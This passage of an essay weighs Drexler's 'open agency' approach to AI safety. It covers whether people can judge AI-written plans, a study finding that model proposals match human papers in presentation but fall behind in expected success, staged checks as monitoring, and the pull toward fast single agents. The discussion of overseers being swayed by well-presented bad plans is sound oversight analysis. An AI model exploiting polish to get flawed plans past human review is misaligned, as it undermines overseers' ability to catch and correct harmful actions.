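A harder objection is that people may be unable to judge the plans either. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of other researchers 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was no higher overall (49%), but it was 68% for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence. A partial remedy is to ask people how sure they are and run a small trial when they are unsure, though this won't catch mistakes that everyone is confident about.

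Drexler answers that other systems have to be able to act on the plans, so the plans must be written out, and people can often read them too. He adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. That is sensible, but it favors plans that are explained well, which can still be bad plans. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by six language models with papers that researchers published later. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The experts noticed the difference, but a person without their knowledge would have had mainly the presentation to go on.

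The comparison was demanding because it included only human ideas that had made it into papers. *IdeaTaste* is also relevant to the hope that many different plans will include an excellent one. The models' proposals, more than 90,000 in all, covered the same topics and methods as the researchers' work but rarely used the same concrete approaches. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper received the worst reviews. Variety alone may therefore give the critics more bad plans to reject.

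### Small steps, and the problem of speed

If a bad plan gets through in the open agency, people can still stop it partway. Suppose a flawed project would waste $100 million over ten equal stages, and a check after each stage has a 50% chance of exposing the flaw. If the checks are independent, the expected loss is about $20 million, so even mediocre monitoring would prevent most of the damage.

This works for flaws that show up early and do harm gradually. A factory's costs, for example, start to rise while it is still half-built. But the hiker's route may go perfectly until she crosses an avalanche slope, and ten earlier checks would all have been favourable. For such dangers, the critics have to find the flaw before anyone acts, and *TASTE* suggests that models do this poorly.

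Some critics of the proposal accept that it is safer but doubt that people will use it. A single agent doesn't have to wait for rival plans, reviews and a human decision, which could matter a great deal in a cyberattack or a war. A single agent also appeals to someone who just wants to tell a machine to make money. These critics expect dangerous single agents to appear anyway, and think other people will need trustworthy agents that act equally fast to defend against them.

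Drexler agrees that dangerous agents may emerge, but argues that the rest of the world's AI systems could together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, without one dominant agent to enforce this. Much of the planning for that defence could happen in advance, when there is time to compare proposals. But he concedes that the defence may require a degree of coordination between people that is difficult to achieve.
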